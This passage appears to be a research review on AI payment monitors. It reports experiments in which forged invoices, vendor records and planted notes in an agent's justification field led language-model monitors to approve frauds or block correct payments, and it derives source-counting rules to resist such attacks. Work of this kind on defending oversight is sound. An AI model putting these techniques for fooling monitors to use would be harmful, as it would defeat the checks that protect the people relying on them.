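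Both of those sets, however, came from attacks that blocked good payments and could not get a fraud approved, so there was no reason to suspect monitors in these sets that voted to approve. Zanolini concluded that false approvals and false blocks needed separate lists. Because that idea came from existing data, a second pre-registered study tested it on new payments and new attacks. This confirmation study had 84 attacks, 6,560 cases and 111,752 verdicts.

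### Approving a fraud

In the pilot, 25 of the 54 attacks got at least one monitor to approve half or more of the frauds, and all 25 altered a source. The largest sets of monitors fooled together were the four that read the invoice, the four that read the vendor record and the four that read the portal. The confirmation study found the same three sets. Monitors that read different sources wrongly approved the same payment in only about 0.1% of that study's 3,120 fraud cases.

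Part of this result follows from the design, since a forged invoice can't mislead a monitor that never reads it. But the design didn't determine how the model families would respond. Forged records misled all four, so mixing families gave no protection against them.

Notes in the justification could also have gotten frauds approved under this design. They reached every monitor, so if they had worked, the sets of monitors fooled together would have spread across sources. In the pilot, they produced one wrong approval in 4,320 verdicts. The pilot's attacker was weak at this kind of attack, so the confirmation study used one that could measure how close most of the monitors came to approving. Even then, no note got its target to approve more than 8.3% of the frauds in practice runs.

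A false notice in a source affected the monitors less uniformly than a forged account number did. In the pilot, a notice that the account had changed led the Qwen monitor that read it to approve 48% of frauds, compared with 45% for Llama, 33% for Gemma and only 1% for Ministral. A forged account number matches the fraudulent payment, so a monitor that compares the two correctly will approve it, whereas a notice works only if the model accepts it as a reason to overlook a mismatch.

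The instructions to the monitors probably helped here. In a test without any attack, the Llama monitor with the vendor record approved 6 of 20 plain frauds. Zanolini then revised the prompt, telling all the monitors to compare the payment with the source field by field and to treat the evidence and the justification as data, not instructions. With the revised prompt, none of them approved any of the 20. Zanolini acknowledges that this prompt may be why persuasion failed to get frauds approved, so monitors with vaguer instructions might be easier to mislead through the justification.

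### What predicted joint failure

Twelve monitors make 66 pairs. For each pair, Zanolini calculated how strongly the two monitors' errors under attack were correlated, then tested what could have predicted this. The table gives rank correlations, which are positive if pairs that score higher on the predictor tend to fail together more:

| Predictor | Pilot | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 0.746 | 0.698 |
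| Same source or same model family | 0.591 | 0.633 |
| Same model family | −0.099 | 0.010 |
| Joint errors on unattacked payments | 0.135 | −0.113 |

A shared source predicted joint failure almost as well as any yes-or-no predictor could. Because only 18 of the 66 pairs share a source, the highest rank correlation this predictor can reach is about 0.77, assuming no two pairs tie on joint failure. For fraud attacks alone, the correlation was 0.771, the value expected if every pair with a shared source failed together more than every pair without one.

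Model family and errors on ordinary payments both predicted almost nothing about which monitors would be fooled together. A designer who chooses monitors by how their errors correlate on ordinary data could therefore choose the wrong ones. Suppose the candidates are Llama reading the invoice, Gemma reading the invoice, and Llama reading the vendor record. On ordinary tests, the two Llama monitors might make similar mistakes, while the two invoice monitors rarely do. The designer would then choose the two invoice monitors, and one forged invoice would mislead both.

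The −0.113 estimate is imprecise because the confirmation study had only 80 unattacked cases, and good monitors seldom err on such cases. Correlations like those Kim and colleagues measured on exam questions still matter for accidental errors, but they aren't a substitute for checking what each monitor reads.

### Blocking a correct payment

By contrast, the largest sets of monitors fooled by blocking attacks contained 8 to 10 of the twelve monitors in both studies and included all three sources. These notes easily fooled monitors from different model families, although Zanolini had first pictured text that works on one family as misleading one row of the grid. The confirmation study had 38 notes aimed at one or two families. Whichever family the attacker had aimed at, all 38 made Ministral block at least half of the correct payments, 17 did the same to Qwen, and 9 did the same to Llama.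 None did so to Gemma on average across its three monitors, even though it was the smallest model.

One note aimed at Gemma fooled ten monitors. The table shows how often each blocked a correct payment:

| Model | Invoice | Vendor record | Web portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 98–100% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| Ministral | 50–65% | 50–65% | 50–65% |
| Qwen | 40% | 58–65% | 58–65% |
| Gemma | 0% | 58–65% | 58–65% |

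Only the Qwen and Gemma monitors reading the invoice stayed below half. A single forged invoice could also get these two to approve a fraud, which limits what any rule for combining the twelve verdicts can achieve.

The two directions probably differ because approval requires every field to match, while a block requires only one reason for doubt. A note can't make two different account numbers match, but it can supply a reason to block a payment whose numbers do match. The account-change notice could hardly get Ministral to approve a fraud, but Ministral was also the easiest model to get to block a correct payment. A monitor that blocks payments readily does well in tests that include only frauds.

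Zanolini had predicted that, in this direction, monitors of the same family would fail together more than monitors with the same source. That prediction failed. The rank correlation for family was only 0.171, while a shared source still predicted joint blocking well, probably because many of the blocking attacks also altered a source. For the notes themselves, the factor that mattered was how readily each model followed planted instructions.

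The notes depended on a single field, the justification. In a separate run, Zanolini hid this field from the same twelve monitors and repeated the attacks that used only that field. No attack then misled any monitor on as many as half of its payments. The highest blocking rate for any model was 6.7%, compared with 5% for the same model without an attack. Hiding the field doesn't make the models more resistant, since it only removes the text they would have followed. An instruction planted in a source would still reach the monitors that read that source. But hiding the justification is an easy precaution when it contains nothing that a monitor needs.

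The list of fooled sets is also incomplete. When Zanolini tried 18 notes from the pilot on new payments, one note fooled all nine Qwen, Gemma and Ministral monitors. No attack in the confirmation study had fooled all nine together. An attacker may therefore be able to fool a larger or different group than any test has found.

### Closed models and DeepSeek

Zanolini then gave a sample of the pilot's cases to much larger models, without pre-registration. Each model read the three sources in separate runs. The attacks were the ones made for the small models, and the table compares all the models on the same 340 cases:

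| Model | Correct payments blocked after a note in the justification | Blocking attacks that fooled the model at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 86.7% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.3% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 28.7% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.3% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 | 8.0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% |

(The last column covers every kind of blocking attack, including those that altered a source.)

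Forged records misled every model in the table, including the three closed models, but no model approved a fraud because of a note in the justification. Opus and Astra gave 2,040 verdicts, and each was wrong exactly when its own source contained a forged record. Argon's errors matched theirs in 1,019 of 1,020 cases. The exception was a correct payment that Argon blocked after a false security notice on the web portal.

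DeepSeek behaved more like the small models, so size alone doesn't make a monitor resistant. It approved 42% of frauds when the source it read contained a notice that the account had changed, and none when it read another source. A notice not to pay made it block 45 of 47 correct payments.

More reasoning had mixed effects. Without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek had followed notes in the justification and blocked 14 of 39 correct payments. With the mode on, in a smaller sample, it no longer followed these notes, but it approved all 15 frauds that came with an account-change notice in the source, up from 4. More reasoning changed no verdicts for Opus and Astra.

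Attacks made for one model can work where copied ones fail, so Zanolini also had other models write notes specifically for Opus. The first set failed in all 640 attempts, 320 for each of two goals, though the true success rate for each goal could still be up to about 1.2%. The second set got no frauds approved but caused Opus to block 11 correct payments, all because of one stray line in the invoice e-mail. Zanolini spent only about $76 on this search, and no one made notes specifically for Astra or Argon.

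### Evidence that looks tampered with

The stray line mentioned a refusal to rewrite a fraud alert but contained no instruction. Opus treated it as a sign that someone had tampered with the invoice. Zanolini then tested 40 correct payments. Opus blocked 30% of them with the stray line, 7% with a milder line about a security filter having flagged the message, and none with a neutral closing line or no added line. In all 44 refusals, Opus reported that the four fields matched but declined because of the suspicious line.

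Astra, Argon and DeepSeek blocked none of these payments, and none of their approvals mentioned the line. Opus was the only model that used any reasoning on these cases, so it isn't clear whether the difference comes from the model or from how much it reasoned.

The study counts the refusals as errors because the payments were correct. A careful clerk might also hold a payment if the invoice seemed altered, so some companies would want this behaviour. However, an attacker could use it to delay payments without planting an instruction, although only monitors that read the suspicious source would react. Opus was also inconsistent across three tries at each of the 40 payments, refusing 22 at least once but only 4 every time.

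### One source per monitor

Every monitor in the two main studies and the additional tests read exactly one of the three sources, so the results don't compare feature-level with decision-level fusion. A single model with all the evidence might detect a conflict between records, but it might also follow a notice planted in any one of them, with no second verdict to correct it. We can't tell from Zanolini's data which effect is larger.

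The task was also unusually tidy, because the vendors were fictional, all the cases were payments, and the user's request was legitimate by assumption. Zanolini expects the results to apply to other actions that a monitor can check against records, such as refunds or changes of bank details. They may not apply to judgement calls, on which good monitors can disagree.

The three sources were independent because Zanolini built them that way, but real records may have a common origin that their readers can't see. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes two reviewers who use different software interfaces. If both interfaces draw on one database, a single fault can mislead both reviewers, even though it seems to take two. The paper's method traces each possible fault to every reviewer it can reach, then finds the smallest number of faults that together reach enough reviewers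 to approve an action. Finding another shared origin can lower that number but never raise it.

He and Yu's results come from proofs and simulations, not tests on actual language models. They also distinguish the reviewers a fault can reach from those it misleads. Zanolini's notes reached twelve monitors and fooled at most ten. Tracing inputs therefore gives an upper limit on how many monitors are fooled, and only testing can show how many of those reached are fooled.

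### Judges that can check for themselves

A false statement can mislead a monitor even when the monitor has access to all the evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four language-model judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check an agent's work. They added a false statement that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully but still failed the work.

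In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the judge investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the supposed expert. More evidence would not have helped in those cases.

The statement was more effective at getting good work rejected than at getting bad work approved on four of the five sets of tasks. The reverse was true on the fifth, a set of software tasks. Zanolini's results mostly point in the same direction, but with a larger difference. Brown and colleagues didn't report whether the four judges failed on the same cases, so their study doesn't show which judges are fooled together.

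The placement of the text, as well as the model version, may explain why these results differ from Opus 5.5's resistance to notes. Brown and colleagues put their statement in the judge's own instructions, which a model has reason to trust, while Zanolini's notes were in a field that the prompt described as data. When Brown and colleagues moved the statement into the middle of the agent's record, its effect fell by about half. A line telling Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier reviews reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the statement corrected from 30% to 12%.

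### Explanations that favour approval

Zanolini's finding that notes rarely get frauds approved may depend on having account numbers to compare. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from five families as judges of answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. Each model assessed the same answer with and without a supporting explanation.

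Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. An ordinary explanation reduced this to 29.7%, and deliberately persuasive ones did not reduce it further. Rejections of correct answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%. The explanations had much the same effect as a more lenient threshold. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so most of the change would not have shown up in accuracy alone.

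Twelve of the 14 judges became more willing to accept. A vote among them would probably shift the same way, because every judge sees the explanation. If an agent's justification had this effect on monitors that judge code or contracts, the monitors fooled into approving would no longer be only those that read the same source. Hiding the justification would then help prevent false approvals as well as false blocks. However, even without an explanation, these judges were much less reliable than Zanolini's monitors, so the effect on such monitors may differ in size.

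### Statements passed between judges

Monitors can also share an input by reading one another's findings. Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, gave seven judges from seven companies a false statement about an image and attributed it to another judge on the panel. The statement overturned 17% to 48% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge. In a separate test with genuine findings, presenting the same statement as the judge's own earlier answer instead of another judge's made no measurable difference.

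Shu's remedy was to have every judge answer a question about the image before reading anyone else's finding. The system then discarded any quoted statement that conflicted with the majority of the other judges' answers. This stopped 85% of the false statements and discarded only 5% of genuine correct ones. The net loss of accuracy from false statements fell from 20.3 percentage points to 0.5. The remedy works because the earlier answers come from the image and not from the statement, so it would not help monitors that had all read the same forged invoice.

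## Should a rule count monitors, weigh them or count their sources?

Suppose four of twelve monitors approve a payment. If all four read the invoice, one forged email could explain their agreement. If two read the invoice and two read the vendor record, an attacker would have had to forge both. A plain vote counts four approvals in either case. Using the fooled sets that Zanolini measured, we can design a rule that distinguishes the two cases, and work out whether any rule could stop every fraud and still pass every correct payment.

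### Lists of monitors that may fail together

Distributed computing addresses this problem with a fail-prone system, a list of the sets of components that may fail together. For example, a designer can list all the computers in one building as one set, instead of assuming that at most three of ten computers will fail, in any combination. According to *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019), Malkhi and Reiter introduced the idea for computers that may behave arbitrarily, and Hirt and Maurer independently developed an equivalent one.

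The classical theory uses a single list, because a faulty computer can both lie and stay silent. For a program that approves actions by checking facts, a reliable rule exists only if no two sets on the list together contain every component. (When several computers must also agree with one another, no three sets may do so.)

For AI monitors, Zanolini keeps two lists, because notes could get correct payments blocked but almost never got frauds approved. Let $M$ be the set of all monitors. Let $A$ be any set that one attack can mislead into approving a bad action, and $R$ any set that one attack can mislead into blocking a good one. A rule that blocks all bad actions and passes all good ones exists exactly when

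$$A \cup R \neq M \quad \text{for every } A \text{ and every } R$$

In words, whenever one attack fools some monitors into approving and another fools some into blocking, at least one monitor must judge correctly under both. Zanolini credits Tas and colleagues with proving in 2023 that a condition of this form is necessary. The new step was to estimate the two lists of fooled sets from attacks instead of assuming them.

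### A proof with three monitors

Suppose that for each payment, an attacker can either forge one record or plant one note. A forged record can make every monitor that reads it wrongly approve or wrongly block the payment. A note can make language models block the payment but never approve it, and it has no effect on a rule engine.

Zanolini compares two pools. In the first, a language model reads the invoice, and two rule engines check the vendor record and the web portal. In the second, language models read the invoice and the portal, and a rule engine checks the vendor record. The table lists the monitors that approve:

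| Payment and attack | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, forged vendor record | Vendor-record engine | Vendor-record engine |
| Correct payment, planted note | Both engines | Vendor-record engine |
| Correct payment, forged vendor record | Invoice model and portal engine | Both models |

The first pool meets the condition, and "approve if at least two monitors approve" is a rule that works:

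1. On a fraud, one forged record misleads one monitor, so there is at most one approval and the rule blocks the payment.
2. On a correct payment, a forged record or a note removes at most one approval. Two remain, so the payment goes through.

No rule works for the second pool:

1. On a fraud with a forged vendor record, the engine approves and both models reject.
2. On a correct payment with a planted note, the engine again approves and both models reject.
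3. Any rule receives the same three verdicts in both cases and must give the same answer. If it approves, the fraud goes through. If it blocks, so does the attacker's note.

Here $A$ contains the engine and $R$ contains the two models, so $A$ and $R$ together make up the whole pool. Weighting the votes or waiting longer can't help, because the verdicts are identical. The two attacks don't have to occur on the same payment, since the designer has to choose the rule before knowing which attack will come.

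The argument extends to pools of any size. If the condition holds, a rule can approve an action unless all the monitors that approve it lie inside a single set $A$. This rule blocks every fraud, because the monitors that approve a fraud always lie inside such a set. It also approves every correct payment. Every monitor outside $R$ approves a correct payment, and those monitors cannot all lie inside one $A$, because $A$ and $R$ would then together contain every monitor, which the condition rules out. When each $A$ consists of the readers of one source, this is the two-source rule, which approves an action only if the approving monitors have read at least two different sources.

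Some pools meet the condition even though no vote works for them. Suppose four model families each read three sources, with one monitor per family on each source. A forged source can mislead its four readers into approving a fraudulent payment, and a single note can persuade every monitor from three of the families to refuse a correct one. The fourth family's three monitors still approve the correct payment, and the two-source rule passes it because they read different sources. A plain vote would have to accept these three approvals but reject the four from the forged source. Weighting the votes doesn't help, because under any weights the readers of some source hold at least a third of the total and the monitors of some family hold at most a quarter. The threshold would have to be above a third to stop the fraud and no higher than a quarter to pass the correct payment.

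### How the rules compared on new attacks

Zanolini compared the rules in the confirmation study by setting their parameters on half of the attacks and testing them on the other half. To make them equally safe, each rule had to approve at most 1% of the frauds in the first half. Among the settings that achieved this, Zanolini chose the one that blocked the fewest correct payments. The test results were:

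| Rule for approving | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Approvers don't all share a source or a model family | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority (at least 7 of 12) | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |

The weighted vote uses log-odds weights, like the Chair–Varshney rule. It did far better than a majority vote, probably because it gave less weight to monitors that were easily persuaded by notes to block payments. The two-source rule still blocked fewer correct payments than the weighted vote, by 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 9.8). When the rule also required different model families, it blocked more correct payments without stopping more frauds, which fits the finding that forged records misled all four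 families.

The advantage shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points when the test attacks targeted a family that the training attacks had not. In three of four cases, it was below the 5-point threshold Zanolini had set in advance for a meaningful difference.

Averages also don't show what an attacker who knows the rule can do. Zanolini simulated an attacker who picks the most damaging of the 84 attacks for each rule. This attacker blocked 10% of correct payments under the two-source rule, 60% under the weighted vote and 100% under a majority vote, but got no fraudulent payments approved under any of them.

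The few frauds that passed the two-source rule did so only when one source was forged and a monitor reading a different source approved the payment by mistake. A stricter version requires at least two approvals to remain whichever source is excluded. It approved no frauds but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

Counting sources helped most when notes could persuade some monitors but not others. With Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as the monitors, the rules that required approval from two of the three sources made no errors in the test. When DeepSeek-V3.2 read all three sources, the two-source rule and a majority vote both blocked 34.5% of correct payments, because one note could persuade all three monitors.

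### The attack that left one source

The note aimed at Gemma defeated the two-source rule in principle, because it reliably fooled ten of the twelve monitors and the other two both read the invoice. A forged invoice can mislead four monitors, including those two. Every monitor is therefore vulnerable to at least one of the attacks, so no rule over the twelve can handle both. The protocol fixed before the study required Zanolini to report this as a negative result.

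The condition describes the worst case, in which all ten fail on the same payment. The effect was milder in practice. Several still approved 35% to 50% of the correct payments, so there was often an approval from another source.

Adding a rule engine that checks the vendor record restored the condition. The engine ignores the note, so under this attack the approvals come from two sources, the invoice and the vendor record. With the engine as a thirteenth monitor, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote. Adding the engine would not be enough under a majority vote, because the ten persuaded monitors would still outvote the engine and the two other monitors that approve.

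A forged record misleads a rule engine as easily as it misleads any other monitor, even though a rule engine can't be persuaded. An attacker who forges two sources can get approvals from the monitors that read them, so the two-source rule lets the fraud through. Requiring three sources would stop this attack, but then two forged sources could block a correct payment if there are fewer than five sources in total.

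If an attacker can forge $b$ independent records, a fraud can collect approvals from $b$ sources, so the rule must require approvals from $b + 1$. On a correct payment, the attacker can use the $b$ forgeries to make the monitors that read them reject it, and use notes to persuade every language model to do the same. To leave $b + 1$ approvals, the pool needs $2b + 1$ monitors that can't be persuaded, each with its own record. For example, it needs three rule engines against one forged record and five against two. Zanolini's thirteen-monitor pool had only one rule engine, so it passed because no tested note persuaded every model, and a stronger note could break it.

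Zanolini concedes that if every source were a structured record, three rule engines could do this job without language models. But invoice e-mails, contract clauses and program changes have no fixed fields, and a payment that matches every record may still be a duplicate. Language models are useful where a check requires interpretation, and a person can handle the cases the rule refuses.

### Likelihood ratios and a budget

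The two-source rule ignores how reliable each monitor is and how much it costs to run. Statistical methods start from both. *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*, by Hua, Baskerville and colleagues (2025), combines monitors with Neyman–Pearson tests, which flag cases whose likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. This is the best possible rule if the probabilities are correct.

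On a fixed budget, running more monitors leaves less money for acting on their warnings. Suppose a company has $100 to check 1,000 actions, and a human review costs $5. A monitor that costs 1 cent per action uses $10 of that, leaving enough to review the 18 most suspicious actions. Adding a better monitor, at 10 cents per action, for the 100 most suspicious actions costs another $10 and leaves enough for 16 reviews. The second monitor is worth having only if the 16 reviews it helps choose find more bad actions than the original 18 would have.

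The cost of running a language model depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that the price per token differs by roughly a factor of ten between tiers of models. Cost also depends on how often a monitor rereads the agent's record. If the record has ten messages of 100 tokens, a monitor that reads each message once processes 1,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything so far after each message processes 5,500.

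The threshold should also depend on how harmful false acceptances and false rejections are. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measures how much this matters when nobody is attacking. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as checking factual claims and reviewing programs. They used half of the test items to choose how many approvals each committee should need, and the other half to measure the resulting loss, which weights each type of error by its harm.

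A majority rule had an average loss of 60.25 on the paper's scale. Choosing the threshold from the costs and each model's error rates, as if errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations reduced it further, to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from the costs, although the correlations changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases.

Correlation can also make a unanimous approval weaker evidence than a split vote. Suppose three monitors each approve 80% of good cases, independently of one another. On bad cases they always err together, which happens 20% of the time. All three approve 51% of good cases and 20% of bad ones, so unanimous approval is only about 2.6 times as likely for a good case as for a bad one. Exactly two approve in 38% of good cases and in no bad ones, so a two-to-one vote for approval proves that the case is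 good. Li and Hai point out that this kind of reversal can occur when errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

### When averaging works

Averaging suits errors that vary by chance from one monitor to the next. If several models read the same blurred scan, one may misread a digit that the others get right. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) separates these reading errors from errors in the source itself. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the source's error, $\nu^2$ the variance of each model's reading error, and $\gamma$ the correlation between the reading errors of two models. As the number of models grows, the variance of their average falls from $\sigma^2 + \nu^2$ towards

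$$\sigma^2 + \gamma\nu^2$$

If $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\nu^2 = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, a single reading has a variance of 5, and averaging any number of readings can't bring the variance below 2. Half of that minimum comes from the source, so using different models wouldn't remove it.

An attack makes the estimated probabilities misleading. Suppose four monitors each err independently on 5% of ordinary cases. If all four approve a payment, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of about 130,000. But if they all read the same forged invoice, their approvals are almost no evidence that the payment is correct.

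A likelihood-ratio rule fitted to attacked cases could learn to give less weight to approvals from one source. But its weights would depend on how often each attack appeared in the data, and an attacker can switch to whichever attack the rule underestimates. The two-source rule requires a correct account of which monitors one forgery can mislead, but no estimate of how often each attack occurs. Zanolini therefore recommends statistical combination for chance errors and rules based on fooled sets for attacks. A designer could use both by averaging several models that read the same source and then requiring approval from two sources, although Zanolini didn't test this combination.

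### Requiring every monitor to approve

Requiring every monitor to approve makes fraud hardest, but it also lets any one monitor block an action. If two monitors each refuse 30% of good cases independently, both approve only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of them. At least one approves 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%. (If they always refused the same cases, 70% would pass under either rule.)

Letting either monitor approve a payment alone would be unsafe, because one forged source would be enough to get it approved. In Zanolini's version of this example, a rule engine has already approved the payment after checking the vendor record, so one more approval brings the number of sources to two. Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained a line that looked like a sign of tampering.

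Requiring every monitor to approve a payment blocked 31% of correct payments in the pool of Opus and Astra monitors, even though these monitors ignore planted notes. This happens because a forged source makes the monitors that read it reject a correct payment.

He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, encountered the same problem with AI agents that repair computer systems. In a pilot with five models and 40 cases, a strict checking program stopped every unsafe action, but it also stopped the repair in all 19 cases that needed one. Their revised design looks for more evidence before it refuses. For example, when a main database server stops responding, it may have crashed, or a network fault may have cut it off while it is still running. Switching to a backup is right after a crash, but after a network fault it leaves two servers acting as the main one. The system can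 first query the server through a separate management connection, which changes nothing and may show which fault occurred.

### Sources with a common origin

A rule that counts sources depends on the designer counting them correctly. Suppose the vendor record and the web portal both copy their account numbers from one upstream database, but the designer counts them as two sources. A single false entry in that database then gets a fraud past the two-source rule.

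Adding reviewers doesn't fix the problem of a shared source, as He and Yu prove in their paper on the illusion of independence. Suppose any two of three reviewers can approve an action, and one faulty database misleads two of them. If two reviewers who use other data are added but the threshold stays at two, the misled pair can still approve the action. Raising the threshold to three or giving one of the pair a different source would help.

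In He and Yu's simulation, a fault in shared evidence led to unsafe approvals in 97.3% of cases when three copies of one model voted by majority. Using three different models barely lowered the rate, to 96.8%, while giving one model three separate sources reduced it to 6.7%. These figures follow from failure probabilities that He and Yu programmed in. The paper also defines 120 tasks for testing real models but reports no results on them.

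Agents that discuss a case before voting can lose whatever independence they had. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) models agents that each move part of the way towards the group's average opinion in every round. If they move halfway each time and learn nothing new, their differences shrink to an eighth after three rounds, but any error they all share remains. The paper concludes that adding agents makes a group more reliable only if it measurably reduces how often many of them are wrong or unusable at once.

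*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) counts the sources for a fact as the smallest number of organisations an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for it. If the United Nations puts a company on a sanctions list and two countries copy the entry, the three listings count as one source, because corrupting the UN's entry removes all three.

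They applied this method to 450 packages from npm, a public collection of software, to count the independent records that confirm where each package's code comes from. About 16% seemed to have three: the npm registry, a signed build record and a statement in the code repository. But GitHub hosts both the repository and the service that produced the build records, so one compromise could falsify both. Once they corrected for this, no package had three independent records.

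Pandey and colleagues also compared joint and separate reading. Five language models prepared payments from five documents, one of which contained a planted instruction in 54 of 80 trials. When a model read all the documents together, four of the five models made fraudulent payments in 72% to 100% of the attacked trials, while Claude Opus 4.8 made none. When the same models read each document separately and a program accepted a value only if at most one source disagreed, none of them made a wrong payment.

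This is strong evidence for separate reading when several sources report the same fact, and the result held for models that obeyed the planted instruction every time. But the joint design had no program to compare the documents, so the test doesn't show how well joint reading would work with one. The test's setup also made the five documents independent.

In practice, evidence often comes from only one source. Among 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists, roughly three-quarters were listed by only one independent authority, even by a generous count. A supplier's new account number may likewise appear only on its invoice. The two-source rule cannot approve such a payment, however many monitors read the invoice. Pandey and colleagues' system accepts a single-source account number only if the bank confirms the account holder's name and the account is already on the company's approved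 list. It treats both records as trustworthy, so an attacker who can change them doesn't need to mislead any monitor.
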